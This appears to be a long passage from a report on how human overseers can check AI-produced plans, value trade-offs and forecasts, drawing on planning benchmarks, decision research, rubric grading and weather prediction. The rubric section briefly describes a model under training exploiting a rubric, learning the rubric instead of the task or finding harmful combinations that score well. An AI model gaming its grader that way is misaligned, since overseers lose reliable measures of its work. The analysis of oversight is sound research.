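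The 30-decision example illustrates the last reason. A rival that copies each decision correctly with 95% probability gets all 30 right only 21% of the time. One mistake replaces one of the 30 payoffs if *K* = 0 and all of them if *K* = 29. With *K* = 29, a copy with a mistake is on average worth no more than a strategy picked at random.

In *Reproducing Knowledge*, a follow-up simulation, Rivkin compared how well a firm and its rivals can reproduce the firm's successful strategy, which the firm may want to repeat in a new place. Both can easily reproduce a simple strategy, and both struggle with a very intricate one. When the strategy is moderately intricate, the firm has an advantage if it knows more than its rivals about why the strategy worked. An overseer therefore has a reason to demand the planner's own notes on which decisions depend on which, although those notes may be wrong.

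Firms also differ in which of their decisions affect each other. *When mimicry leads to divergence* points out that some airlines plan their fleet mainly around engineering and maintenance, while others plan it around sales and marketing. If a competitor's fleet choice worked because of its maintenance system, an airline without that system can't easily predict how the same choice would turn out. So the success of one part of a plan at one firm is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

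The NK model has been influential. *Effective Search in Rugged Performance Landscapes* (2018), a review, applies its search for a high peak to new products, technologies and business models. But these are simulations, so they show what would follow if strategies had such payoffs and don't measure how tightly the decisions in real strategies interact. Random payoffs are also a harsh assumption, since a real airline that drops its meals usually still knows roughly what its aircraft cost to run. If Simon was right that most systems are nearly decomposable, few real strategies come close to *K* = 29.

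### Planning benchmarks

Travel plans are a better source of measurements, because researchers can give an AI system all the relevant timetables and prices and check its plan by computer. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. Some requirements were local, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine, while others applied to the whole plan, such as a total budget or a ban on overlapping activities. Zhang and colleagues considered the whole-plan requirements in TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, too coarse. TravelPlanner only asked for day-by-day plans, whereas DeepPlanning asks for a schedule accurate to the minute.

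One sample itinerary covers a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people, with 28 entries and a total cost of 2,923 yuan. An overseer can rule out overlaps by comparing each entry with the next, which takes 27 comparisons, and can check the budget by adding up the costs. These requirements depend on the whole plan but take little work to check. In the benchmark, a language model converts each itinerary into a standard format, and ordinary code then runs 21 feasibility checks in eight groups, plus checks of the traveller's personal requirements.

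Producing a correct plan was much harder. The best model, GPT-5.2, met every requirement in 35.0% of its travel plans. On average it passed 88.5% of the eight groups of feasibility checks, and it met all the personal requirements in 83.3% of plans. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine individually correct actions into a coherent plan.

The gap between those scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a plan that has to pass nine tests will often fail one of them even if its parts don't interact. If a plan had an independent 88.5% chance of passing each of the eight groups and an 83.3% chance of meeting the personal requirements, it would pass everything about 31% of the time. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than that. The same calculation gives 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 22.7%.

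In 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common errors were whole-plan errors. The model made 153 of these, including overlapping activities and poor combinations of coupons. In the travel tasks, it made 101 whole-plan errors, but it also made 86 errors in which it ignored an unstated local limit, such as booking a flight for four people when only two tickets were left. Checking each booking against the timetable and ticket data would catch many of these local errors.

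The shopping tasks are different because many of them ask for the cheapest set of products, and coupons can make a more expensive item part of the cheapest basket. The researchers adjusted each task to have exactly one best answer, and the computer compares the model's basket with that answer. GPT-5.2 matched it 54.2% of the time. An overseer who doesn't have the best answer would need to rule out every cheaper basket.

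With 12 items and ten candidates for each, there are a trillion possible baskets. If a coupon depends only on the total price, she can avoid trying them all by adding one item at a time and keeping a list of the totals possible so far. If prices are whole numbers of yuan and no basket costs more than 20,000, this takes at most 2.4 million additions, which a computer can do almost instantly. If coupons apply to particular combinations of products, there may be no such shortcut.

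These scores date from January 2026, and newer models probably do better. The benchmark also covers only travel and shopping, where every relevant fact is in a database. A strategy for a company or a government usually depends on facts that nobody has yet.

### Research plans that people carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how expert ratings of a plan change after someone carries it out. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas in language processing, some written by researchers and others by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI system, to experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each project running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

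| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which shows that the experts' first ratings were too generous to the AI ideas. The study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better, because the final difference between the groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

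The first ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would score best afterwards. Correlations between the scores before and after ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But with only 19 ideas in one group and 24 in the other, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which weakens any correlation, so the first ratings may have contained some useful information that the study was too small to detect.

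Si and colleagues compared reviewers' comments from before and after the experiments. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, nearly all reviewers discussed the measured performance. They also raised missing comparisons with older methods, heavy computing requirements and badly chosen measures of success, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

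An explicit check could have found some of these problems in advance. A reviewer could have discovered in a few minutes that one AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and that another planned to use two datasets that lacked the information it needed. Six AI ideas proposed studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Estimating the cost would have revealed this weakness too. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main result.

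Reading more could not have settled whether a new method beats the old ones, but a small pilot experiment might have. The study therefore suggests that much of the experts' error came from missing facts, and gives little reason to think they failed to combine the facts they had.

All the ideas were ways of prompting language models that people could carry out within three months. Plans that take years and involve many organisations might be much harder to judge in advance, but comparable experiments on them would be very expensive.

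### Splitting a strategic decision into assessments

The reviewers in that study each gave an overall score along with the separate ones, and a strong first impression can easily influence all of these scores. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the Mediating Assessments Protocol to reduce this effect. The protocol draws partly on research into hiring, where unreliable judgment is a familiar problem.

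Suppose an airline's board is deciding whether to buy a smaller rival. Before discussing the deal, it lists the questions that the decision depends on, such as the condition of the fleet, the value of the routes and the size of the debts. Analysts answer each question as independently as possible, comparing the rival with similar companies where they can. At the meeting, the board takes the questions one at a time, and members write down their own estimates, discuss them and estimate again. The board forms an overall view only at the end, and may use intuition to do so. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from the book *Noise*, describes this procedure.

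The protocol makes the inputs explicit and combines them with a learned evaluation rather than a weighted sum, so it can still account for interactions that the board notices. However, analysts who work separately may miss an interaction between their subjects. The rival's aircraft might be in good condition and its routes valuable, but the aircraft might be too large for the airports on those routes, and somebody has to compare the two assessments to discover this. Ten assessments form only 45 pairs, so the board could ask about each pair.

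Research on hiring is indirect evidence for the protocol. Companies hire many people for similar jobs and can see how they perform, whereas a board may buy only one airline in a decade. Published tests of the protocol on strategic decisions seem to be scarce, if there are any. Researchers could give the same file to many boards and measure whether those using the protocol agree more often. They wouldn't have to wait for outcomes, but agreement wouldn't show that the boards were right.

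### Wicked problems

Some theorists doubt that planners can list the right questions in advance. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made the best-known case in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called many problems of social policy "wicked", meaning stubborn and tricky. They argued that what a planner needs to know about a problem depends on which solutions she is considering, so she can't define the problem first and solve it afterwards. A policy's effects also continue to spread for years, so no test of it is ever complete. A city can't build a freeway just to see how it works, because it can't easily undo the result.

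The claim about defining the problem matters most for checking a plan in parts. If it is correct, the overseer has no settled dependency graph to work from, because each new proposal can add questions and connections. The endless spread of effects makes outcomes hard to check. In the freeway example, mistakes are expensive, but an irreversible plan could still have few dependencies and be easy to check on paper.

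Trying out one part of a policy can be misleading too. If a city closes one street to cars, drivers can use the next street and traffic may hardly change, but if it closes 20 neighbouring streets, they have no nearby alternative. A successful trial on one street therefore doesn't show that the full plan would work. A traffic model might, if it correctly predicts how drivers will respond.

*What Is so Wicked About Wicked Problems?* argues that people use the label too freely, since many of the problems they call wicked don't meet a strict version of the definition. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept altogether. They think a problem becomes hard to settle when the people involved are far apart in their ideas and interests and refuse to move closer. Practitioners cope by opening some sub-questions and closing others until they have partial answers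 they can act on.

On this view, planners can often divide up a problem once the parties agree on how to divide it. That seems plausible for disputes about a plan's goals, which are disputes about values. But people can agree on every sub-question and still miss a physical interaction between two answers, as in the street example. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas*, add that public administration researchers have mostly discussed wicked problems without examining the planning dilemmas that Rittel and Webber connected them to. These arguments are all conceptual, so they give no estimate of how many real planning problems are hard to divide.

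### Opponents who respond to the plan

Rivkin's model of imitation deliberately left out strategic moves by rivals. Such moves can mean that a plan has to be judged as a whole even if its parts barely interact. An airline might decide separately to open a new route, borrow money for aircraft and cut its fares, and each decision might make sense alone. A rival who sees all three could start a price war when the loan payments begin.

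If the plan has ten stages and the rival has four possible replies at each, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of replies. The overseer can often merge sequences that end with the same cash for the airline and the same fares and routes for both companies, as a model checker does with threads. This helps less if the rival remembers old grievances or learns from earlier moves.

Opponents also make rare weaknesses much more important. If only one of the million sequences ruins the airline, a simulation that picks replies at random will almost certainly miss it, but a capable rival will look for it and may well find it. A good average result in simulation is therefore poor evidence that a plan will survive an opponent.

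The overseer also has to predict how well the opponent reasons. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland describe a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 67. If everyone realises this, the target must be below 45, and if everyone realises that too, it must be below 30. Repeating the argument leaves only 0. When a class played the game, the average was 32.93 and the target was 21.95. An overseer could have checked every step of the argument for choosing 0 and found no mistake in the logic, but the plan would still have lost because the other players didn't reason that far.

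## Value trade-offs: statistical studies of how people weigh considerations

Even if an overseer could predict everything a plan would do, she would still have to decide whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two sites for a new hospital. Site B costs more than site A, but patients would reach it sooner, and the city would have to demolish some homes at either site. If the overall judgment is a sum, the overseer can check one consideration at a time and add up the results, even though people often feel that they can only weigh such things all at once.

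### When a value judgment splits into a sum

Suppose the city council subtracts one point for every £1 million, three for every minute of the average journey and two for every home.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £60 million | £80 million |
| Average journey | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Homes demolished | 10 | 10 |
| Score | −140 | −136 |

Site B scores four points higher. If each site required 30 demolitions, both scores would fall by 40 and B would still be four points ahead. So the council can choose between a cheaper site and a closer one without knowing how many homes it would demolish, as long as the number is the same at both.

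Economists call the general condition mutual preferential independence. It requires that, for any group of considerations, the ranking of options that differ only within that group stays the same whatever fixed levels the other considerations have. Every sum meets this condition, because the fixed considerations add the same number to both options. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that preferences meeting the condition can be represented by a sum if at least three considerations matter and the preferences satisfy some technical conditions, such as continuity. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook explains how an analyst can test for this independence by questioning the decision-maker.

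The condition fails if the third consideration is whether the hospital will have an emergency department. If it will, the council prefers site B, because eight minutes can decide whether a patient survives. Otherwise patients come for planned appointments, and the council would rather save £20 million and build at site A. Adding up separate scores can't produce both preferences, because the emergency department would add the same number to both sites' totals and so couldn't change which site scores higher.

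### Sums over small groups

The council can still judge the options in parts, by giving one score to the cost and another to the journey time and emergency department together, then adding the two. This is generalized additive independence, in which the value is a sum over possibly overlapping groups of considerations.

*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013, first presented in 1995) showed how to draw such a judgment as a graph. A line connects two considerations if they need a joint score. If every path from one part of the graph to another passes through some set of considerations, the value splits into two terms that share only that set. An overseer can work through this dependency graph in the same way as the program settings.

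With 30 yes-or-no considerations, a plain sum needs 60 numbers. If every pair needs a joint score, the sum needs 1,740. A judgment that doesn't split at all needs just over a billion. (Any judgment fits the form if one group can contain everything, so the form helps only when the groups are small.)

Risk makes the condition stricter. In Bacchus and Grove's example, a person assigns a value of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. A sum that gives two points for health and one for wealth ranks these four outcomes correctly. Two gambles each offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. In the first, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the average value is 2. In the second, the person gets both or neither, and the average value is 2.5. Any plain sum gives the two gambles the same average score. An overseer could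 therefore use a sum that ranks every certain outcome correctly and still misjudge an AI system's advice when the outcomes are uncertain.

Asking about one consideration at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the person always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of health, whether wealthy or not, and the one with the higher chance of wealth, whether healthy or not. When each consideration is independent only in this weaker sense, the full formula may need a separate constant for every combination of considerations.

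### Preferences written as rules

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate each with a number. A CP-net is a collection of such preferences, each of which may depend on other choices. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014; first appeared in 2008) gives the example of a diner who prefers meat if she is drinking red wine and fish if she is drinking white. She also prefers red wine if she is having meat and white if she is having fish.

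A diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish can improve a meal of white wine and meat by changing either the wine or the food. One option dominates another if a series of single changes, each an improvement, leads from the second to the first. Both matched meals dominate both mismatched ones, but no such series connects the two matched meals, so the rules don't determine which of them she prefers.

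Each link in a chain can be checked on its own, but the chain may be very long. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that deciding whether one option dominates another is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof turns planning problems into preference problems, with each action in a plan becoming an improvement to an option. Comparisons are easier for some sets of rules in which the dependencies don't form a loop. The diner's rules do form one, because her choices of food and wine depend on each other.

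Rules can also contradict each other without any single rule looking wrong. Suppose someone prefers red shoes with a red coat and black shoes with a black coat, but also prefers a black coat with red shoes and a red coat with black shoes. If she starts with both in red, she improves her outfit by changing the coat, then the shoes, then the coat, then the shoes, and ends up back where she started. Goldsmith and colleagues showed that detecting such cycles is as hard as comparing two options.

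These are worst-case results, and a computer can easily check a short list of rules. But an overseer who writes 30 individually sensible rules about values may have no practical way to work out what they imply together. If she had scores for small groups of considerations instead, she could compare any two options by adding up each one's scores, so the difficulty here comes partly from writing her preferences as rules.

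### Simple sums that imitate experts

None of this establishes which kind of judgment people make. Psychologists have studied this by giving experts a set of numbers about each case and finding the weighted sum that best reproduces the experts' verdicts. They then compare both the experts' verdicts and the weighted sum's results with what turned out to be true.

In Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), 29 clinical psychologists looked at 861 patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. Hospitals had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Many clinicians believed that such ratings depended on the whole pattern of scores, not on the individual scores.

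On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sums that imitated them reached 0.31, although Goldberg had fitted the sums to the ratings without using the diagnoses. The best psychologist reached 0.39, and a formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two reached 0.44.

A weighted sum that imitates a psychologist's judgments can outperform the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, but the sum always uses the same weights.

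Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes much of the inconsistency. The average rating reached 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 of the sum fitted to it. The gap is small, and the sum did better in three of the seven groups of patients. Still, the result suggests that the psychologists noticed something real that a sum leaves out, and that their inconsistency hid it when Goldberg assessed them individually.

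In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked whether experts' weights mattered at all. He compared the experts' judgments with sums that kept the direction of each effect but used random or equal weights. The table gives correlations with the true values.

| What people judged | Judges | Sums imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
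| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did best in every row, and random weights did about as well as the experts' own. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In another study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a weighted combination of the features did.

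Dawes states that for this to work, a higher value on each variable must predict a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. For example, a better test score should never count against an applicant because of something else in the file.

A later review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), covered nearly 320,000 judgments in 259 experimental and real-world settings (the published 2008 version counts 249). People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and the sums that imitated those judgments would have reached 0.64.

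The review also measured whether people knew something the sums missed, by correlating the part of their judgments that a sum couldn't explain with the part of the truth that a sum couldn't explain. The average correlation was 0.05, but Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero for the many papers that didn't report it. It averaged 0.13 where people had to find or interpret the evidence themselves and 0.03 where researchers gave them the numbers. Part of that difference probably comes from evidence the researchers didn't know people were using, so it doesn't necessarily reflect interactions. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews hadn't properly corrected for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

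### Hiring and admissions

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared mechanical methods, which apply one formula to every applicant, with holistic methods, in which an expert or committee combines the same information by judgment. The review covers 25 samples from 17 studies, and the table gives each method's average correlation with later outcomes.

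| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information than the formula used. But some of the formulas had weights fitted to the same people whose outcomes they predicted, which overstates their accuracy. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas lost their advantage on two of the five outcomes, though the experts never did better. Seventeen studies is also a modest number for five outcomes.

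These results are evidence against the last step of the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which a board combines separate assessments by intuition, although strategic decisions differ from one another more than hiring decisions do. The results support the protocol's earlier steps, because the formulas depend on someone scoring each part well.

### What a good fit can hide

The ellipses in Dawes's table had no plain sum behind them. Their true value was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* stood for size, shape and shade, so every term was an interaction between two features. An equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Two ellipses with features 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 7 have the same sum, but their true values are 27 and 15. A sum that fits well is therefore weak evidence that considerations don't interact. (The masking experiments on language models tested for interactions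 directly, and found that single effects alone often left out much of a verdict.)

For an overseer, the worst case is a rare interaction between factors that determines the right judgment. Suppose a doctor scores 1,000 treatment plans, and a weighted sum reproduces 999 of her scores. The remaining plan combines two drugs that are each beneficial alone but lethal together, and the sum recommends it because it adds their benefits. This mistake barely lowers the correlation between the sum and her scores, because a correlation doesn't account for how much harm an error does. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method implicitly penalises errors only by their squared size, treating overestimates and underestimates alike, which may not suit real decisions.

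Critics had raised a similar objection to Dawes, about the harm done by different mistakes. He replied that they hadn't specified any such harm, and that admissions are a matter of ranking applicants, which a correlation reflects well. That is a good answer for admissions, where a university wants roughly the best applicants and can tolerate a few bad choices, but it is much weaker where one bad approval can't be undone.

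An overseer can combine a sum with a list of exceptions, such as pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. A pharmacist can look up each pair in a treatment plan, but someone has to compile the list first.

### From predictions to values

Almost all of these studies concern predictions, where a later diagnosis or grade shows whether the expert or the sum was right. No later event settles a disagreement between the two about how many demolished homes an eight-minute saving is worth. The sum may have removed an inconsistency, or it may have left out something the expert noticed.

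Goldberg's averaged ratings suggest a way to tell whether an expert's verdict differs from the sum because she is inconsistent or because the sum omits an interaction. If she gives the same verdict a month later, and other experts independently agree with her, inconsistency doesn't explain the difference. The experts could still be wrong, because they might share a prejudice, but their agreement would give the overseer a reason to look for a missing interaction.

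Dawes describes one real value trade-off. In 1974 the Denver police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said these bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the choice of a bullet into two parts. Policymakers chose the criteria, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three without deciding how much each should count. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. This identified a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and a lower risk of injury. The city council and the other parties accepted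 it.

The case shows that a weighted sum can settle a bitter dispute, but the weights affected the result less than it might seem. All but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. The ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so counting both gave what was nearly a single consideration two thirds of the total weight. An overseer who checks a value judgment in parts therefore has to check the list of parts too, since splitting one concern into two can double its influence.

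### The philosophical case against summing

Many philosophers doubt that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, a property that *The Significance of Value Additivity* calls additivity. In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming additivity, and called wholes that violate it "organic unities". The paper's examples include mediocre footballers who may beat a team of brilliant individualists by coordinating well, and tasty ingredients that may make a disgusting dish.

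Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticises a common way of arguing in ethics, which he calls the contrast argument. A philosopher compares two cases that differ in a single factor, such as pushing a stranger into a river and failing to pull him out. If pushing seems worse, the philosopher concludes that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. This assumes that the factor makes the same difference everywhere, as it would in a sum. But if the stranger is a murderer who was about to attack, pushing him in and leaving him there may seem equally justified. No fixed penalty for doing harm fits both pairs of cases, just as no fixed score for an emergency department fitted the council's two verdicts.

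Jonathan Dancy goes further with his holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. That an activity is fun is usually a reason to do it, but if the fun comes from watching someone suffer, it may make the activity worse. Such cases don't meet Dawes's condition, so the success of sums at predicting grades is little evidence that sums would work in them.

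Defenders of addition can reply by describing the considerations more precisely. If "fun" becomes "fun that doesn't come from anyone's suffering", it may always count in favour. They can also assign a combination its own value and add it to the values of its parts. Both replies work for any judgment, so they settle less than they appear to. In the worst case, the list of refined considerations has an entry for every possible combination and doesn't help an overseer.

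The objections have a similar weakness, because their examples show that considerations interact but not how many interact at once. A football team of 11 has 55 pairs of players, so if good coordination mostly means that pairs play well together, someone could score a team with 11 individual ratings and 55 joint ones. The examples of the emergency department and the murderer in the river also need only interactions between pairs. Under holism, the number of ratings needed to reconstruct a moral judgment would grow exponentially with the number of considerations only if large groups of them routinely interacted in ways that no smaller groups explain. The standard examples give little evidence of that, though they may be short only because philosophers choose examples that readers can grasp.

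### Grading AI answers by written criteria

AI developers increasingly judge the quality of an answer by adding up points. They write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model decide which criteria the answer meets. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for medical conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good answer should include and negative points for harmful things, and the score depends on the total.

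A rubric shows how much each criterion contributes to a total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three raters score six essays by Korean students and 24 by language models on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and spelling conventions and suitable register (the level of formality) accounted for 8.19 of those points. A reader who thinks these two criteria count for too much can halve their weight, which reduces the gap to about 14 points. A single overall grade wouldn't allow this correction. The study is small, however, and the raters had helped to develop the rubric.

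Scoring criteria separately also exposes faults in the grader. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judge recognised 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity, a gap that an overall score would have hidden. The researchers also used the criteria for training. An AI peer reviewer's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 after feedback on which criteria it had failed, and rewarding a model for each criterion it met improved how well it followed instructions on one test. If the same rubric supplies both the feedback and the final score, part of a gain like this may come from learning the rubric rather than the task. *Autorubric* also warns that consistent scores don't show that a rubric measures the right thing.

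Training makes it more dangerous for a rubric to omit interactions between its criteria. For example, a rubric for advice about chest pain might reward both telling the patient to call an ambulance and reassuring her that most chest pain is harmless. An answer that does both could lead her to stay home. The rubric's writers could check each pair of criteria for conflicts and penalize any they find. But a model that tries millions of answers during training may find a harmful combination the writers never considered.

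Recent comparisons of grading methods are less directly relevant here than their terminology suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) distinguishes judging one criterion at a time from "holistic" judging, in which a model reads the whole rubric at once. The researchers preferred separate judgments to avoid the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgments of the others. But both methods produce a verdict for each criterion, not a single grade for the whole answer.

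*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested how well models grade students' answers in economics and medicine. The best models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. However, both human and machine totals were sums of criterion scores, and the researchers note that summing can hide differences on individual criteria. They still recommend human review, and validation for each task and criterion.

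A more direct test would give experts pairs of answers with the same rubric total and ask which is better overall. If the experts chose at random, the rubric would contain nearly everything they care about. If they consistently chose the same answer, the rubric would be missing a criterion, giving one the wrong weight or ignoring an interaction between criteria, and the experts' reasons might help identify which.

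## Forecasts about chaotic systems: predictions and outcomes

By Wednesday, anyone can see whether Tuesday's weather forecast was right, so an overseer of a weather forecasting system can rely on outcomes much more than she could when judging a value trade-off. She also needs outcomes more, because she can check every step behind a forecast and still not know whether to believe it.

### Correct steps and wrong forecasts

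A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran a German model called ICON with cells about 20 km across and updates every 36 simulated seconds. If each update uses a cell and its eight neighbours, the cell's value depends on 441 cells after ten updates and on more than 40,000 after a hundred. After a thousand updates, or ten hours of simulated weather, it can depend on a cell on the opposite side of the world.

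The calculation is still easy to check in parts. Redoing one update takes nine cells' values, and a forecast twice as long has only twice as many updates. But the calculation starts from measurements, which are always slightly wrong, and those small errors can grow until the forecast fails, even if every update is correct.

### How much better data helps

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow by roughly the same factor every day until they are as large as the ordinary differences between one day's weather and another's. Before then, a starting error δ that grows at a rate λ per day reaches δ × e^(λt) after t days. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate, which happens after about (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ) days.

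Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35, and the user can tolerate an error of 2 °C.

| Starting error | Useful horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | 6.6 days |
| 0.02 °C | 13.3 days |
| 0.002 °C | 19.9 days |

Each tenfold increase in the accuracy of the starting data extends the forecast by 6.6 days. A 60-day forecast would need starting temperatures accurate to about two billionths of a degree.

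In the example of 30 interacting program settings, a similar number was the count of combinations to check, and a cleverer procedure can sometimes avoid checking them all. In a chaotic system, the precision required of the data grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. The calculation stays manageable, since a 60-day forecast needs six times as many updates as a ten-day one and seven or eight more decimal places. But the forecaster doesn't know those extra digits, and neither more explicit reasoning nor trained intuition can supply them, because both have to work from the same measurements.

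How fast errors grow depends on what the forecaster measures. When Selz and Craig started the weather model ICON with realistic errors, its errors in high-altitude winds doubled in about 20 hours. At that rate, starting data ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 2.7 days.

### A limit that better data may not move

According to the formula, a forecast can be of any length if the data are good enough. This holds for the simple three-equation system that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow* (1963). But *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that some fluids have a fixed forecast horizon "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

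Errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in a small eddy soon affects the cloud around it, and then the storm that contains the cloud. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives the example of a model that can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of its grid cells adds only three and a half days, because errors in the finer details double twice as fast. Each further halving adds half as much time as the one before, so even infinitely many would extend the forecast only to 14 days.

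Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly imply such a limit. Lorenz's use of equations for two-dimensional flow is also a known weakness in his argument, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* identifies it as the main objection to his model.

More realistic simulations support a limit. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the ICON weather model with ten levels of starting error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. At first, smaller errors lengthened the forecast horizon as the formula predicts. Below about a tenth of today's level, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Those numbers depend on the error threshold, which Selz and Craig chose arbitrarily.

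An overseer can partly test a single forecast before the outcome is known. Meteorologists run an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and see how widely the results spread. If 45 of them predict a storm, small errors in the starting data probably won't change that prediction. Comparing the runs won't expose a mistake that all 50 share.

### Weather models that learn from past weather

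Some of the best weather forecasts now come from neural networks that are not programmed with the laws of physics. Developers train them on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. Their forecasts are learned evaluations, which weather services accept because earlier forecasts were accurate.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed the best operational physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). The model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Weather services have since invested heavily in such models. FERS's *Data driven climate modelling* reports that the European forecasting centre ECMWF set up a 50-member team for its own model, AIFS, and that the American agency NOAA has released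 a suite of AI-driven models.

In Selz and Craig's first study, a set of forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather model took 16 hours on one processor core, while ICON took 2,900 core-hours at a similar resolution and 1.3 million with cells 2.5 km across. After three days, all three sets of forecasts had similar errors in high-altitude winds. However, these totals exclude the computation used to train Pangu-Weather, and its training data came from a physics-based model that had filled the gaps between observations.

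### Weather that has never happened before

A model with good average accuracy could still fail on the rare days that matter most. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated how often places would break heat, cold and wind records, and by how much. The more a new record exceeded the old one, the larger the errors were. Part of this apparent failure to handle conditions outside the training data comes from how that study scored the forecasts.

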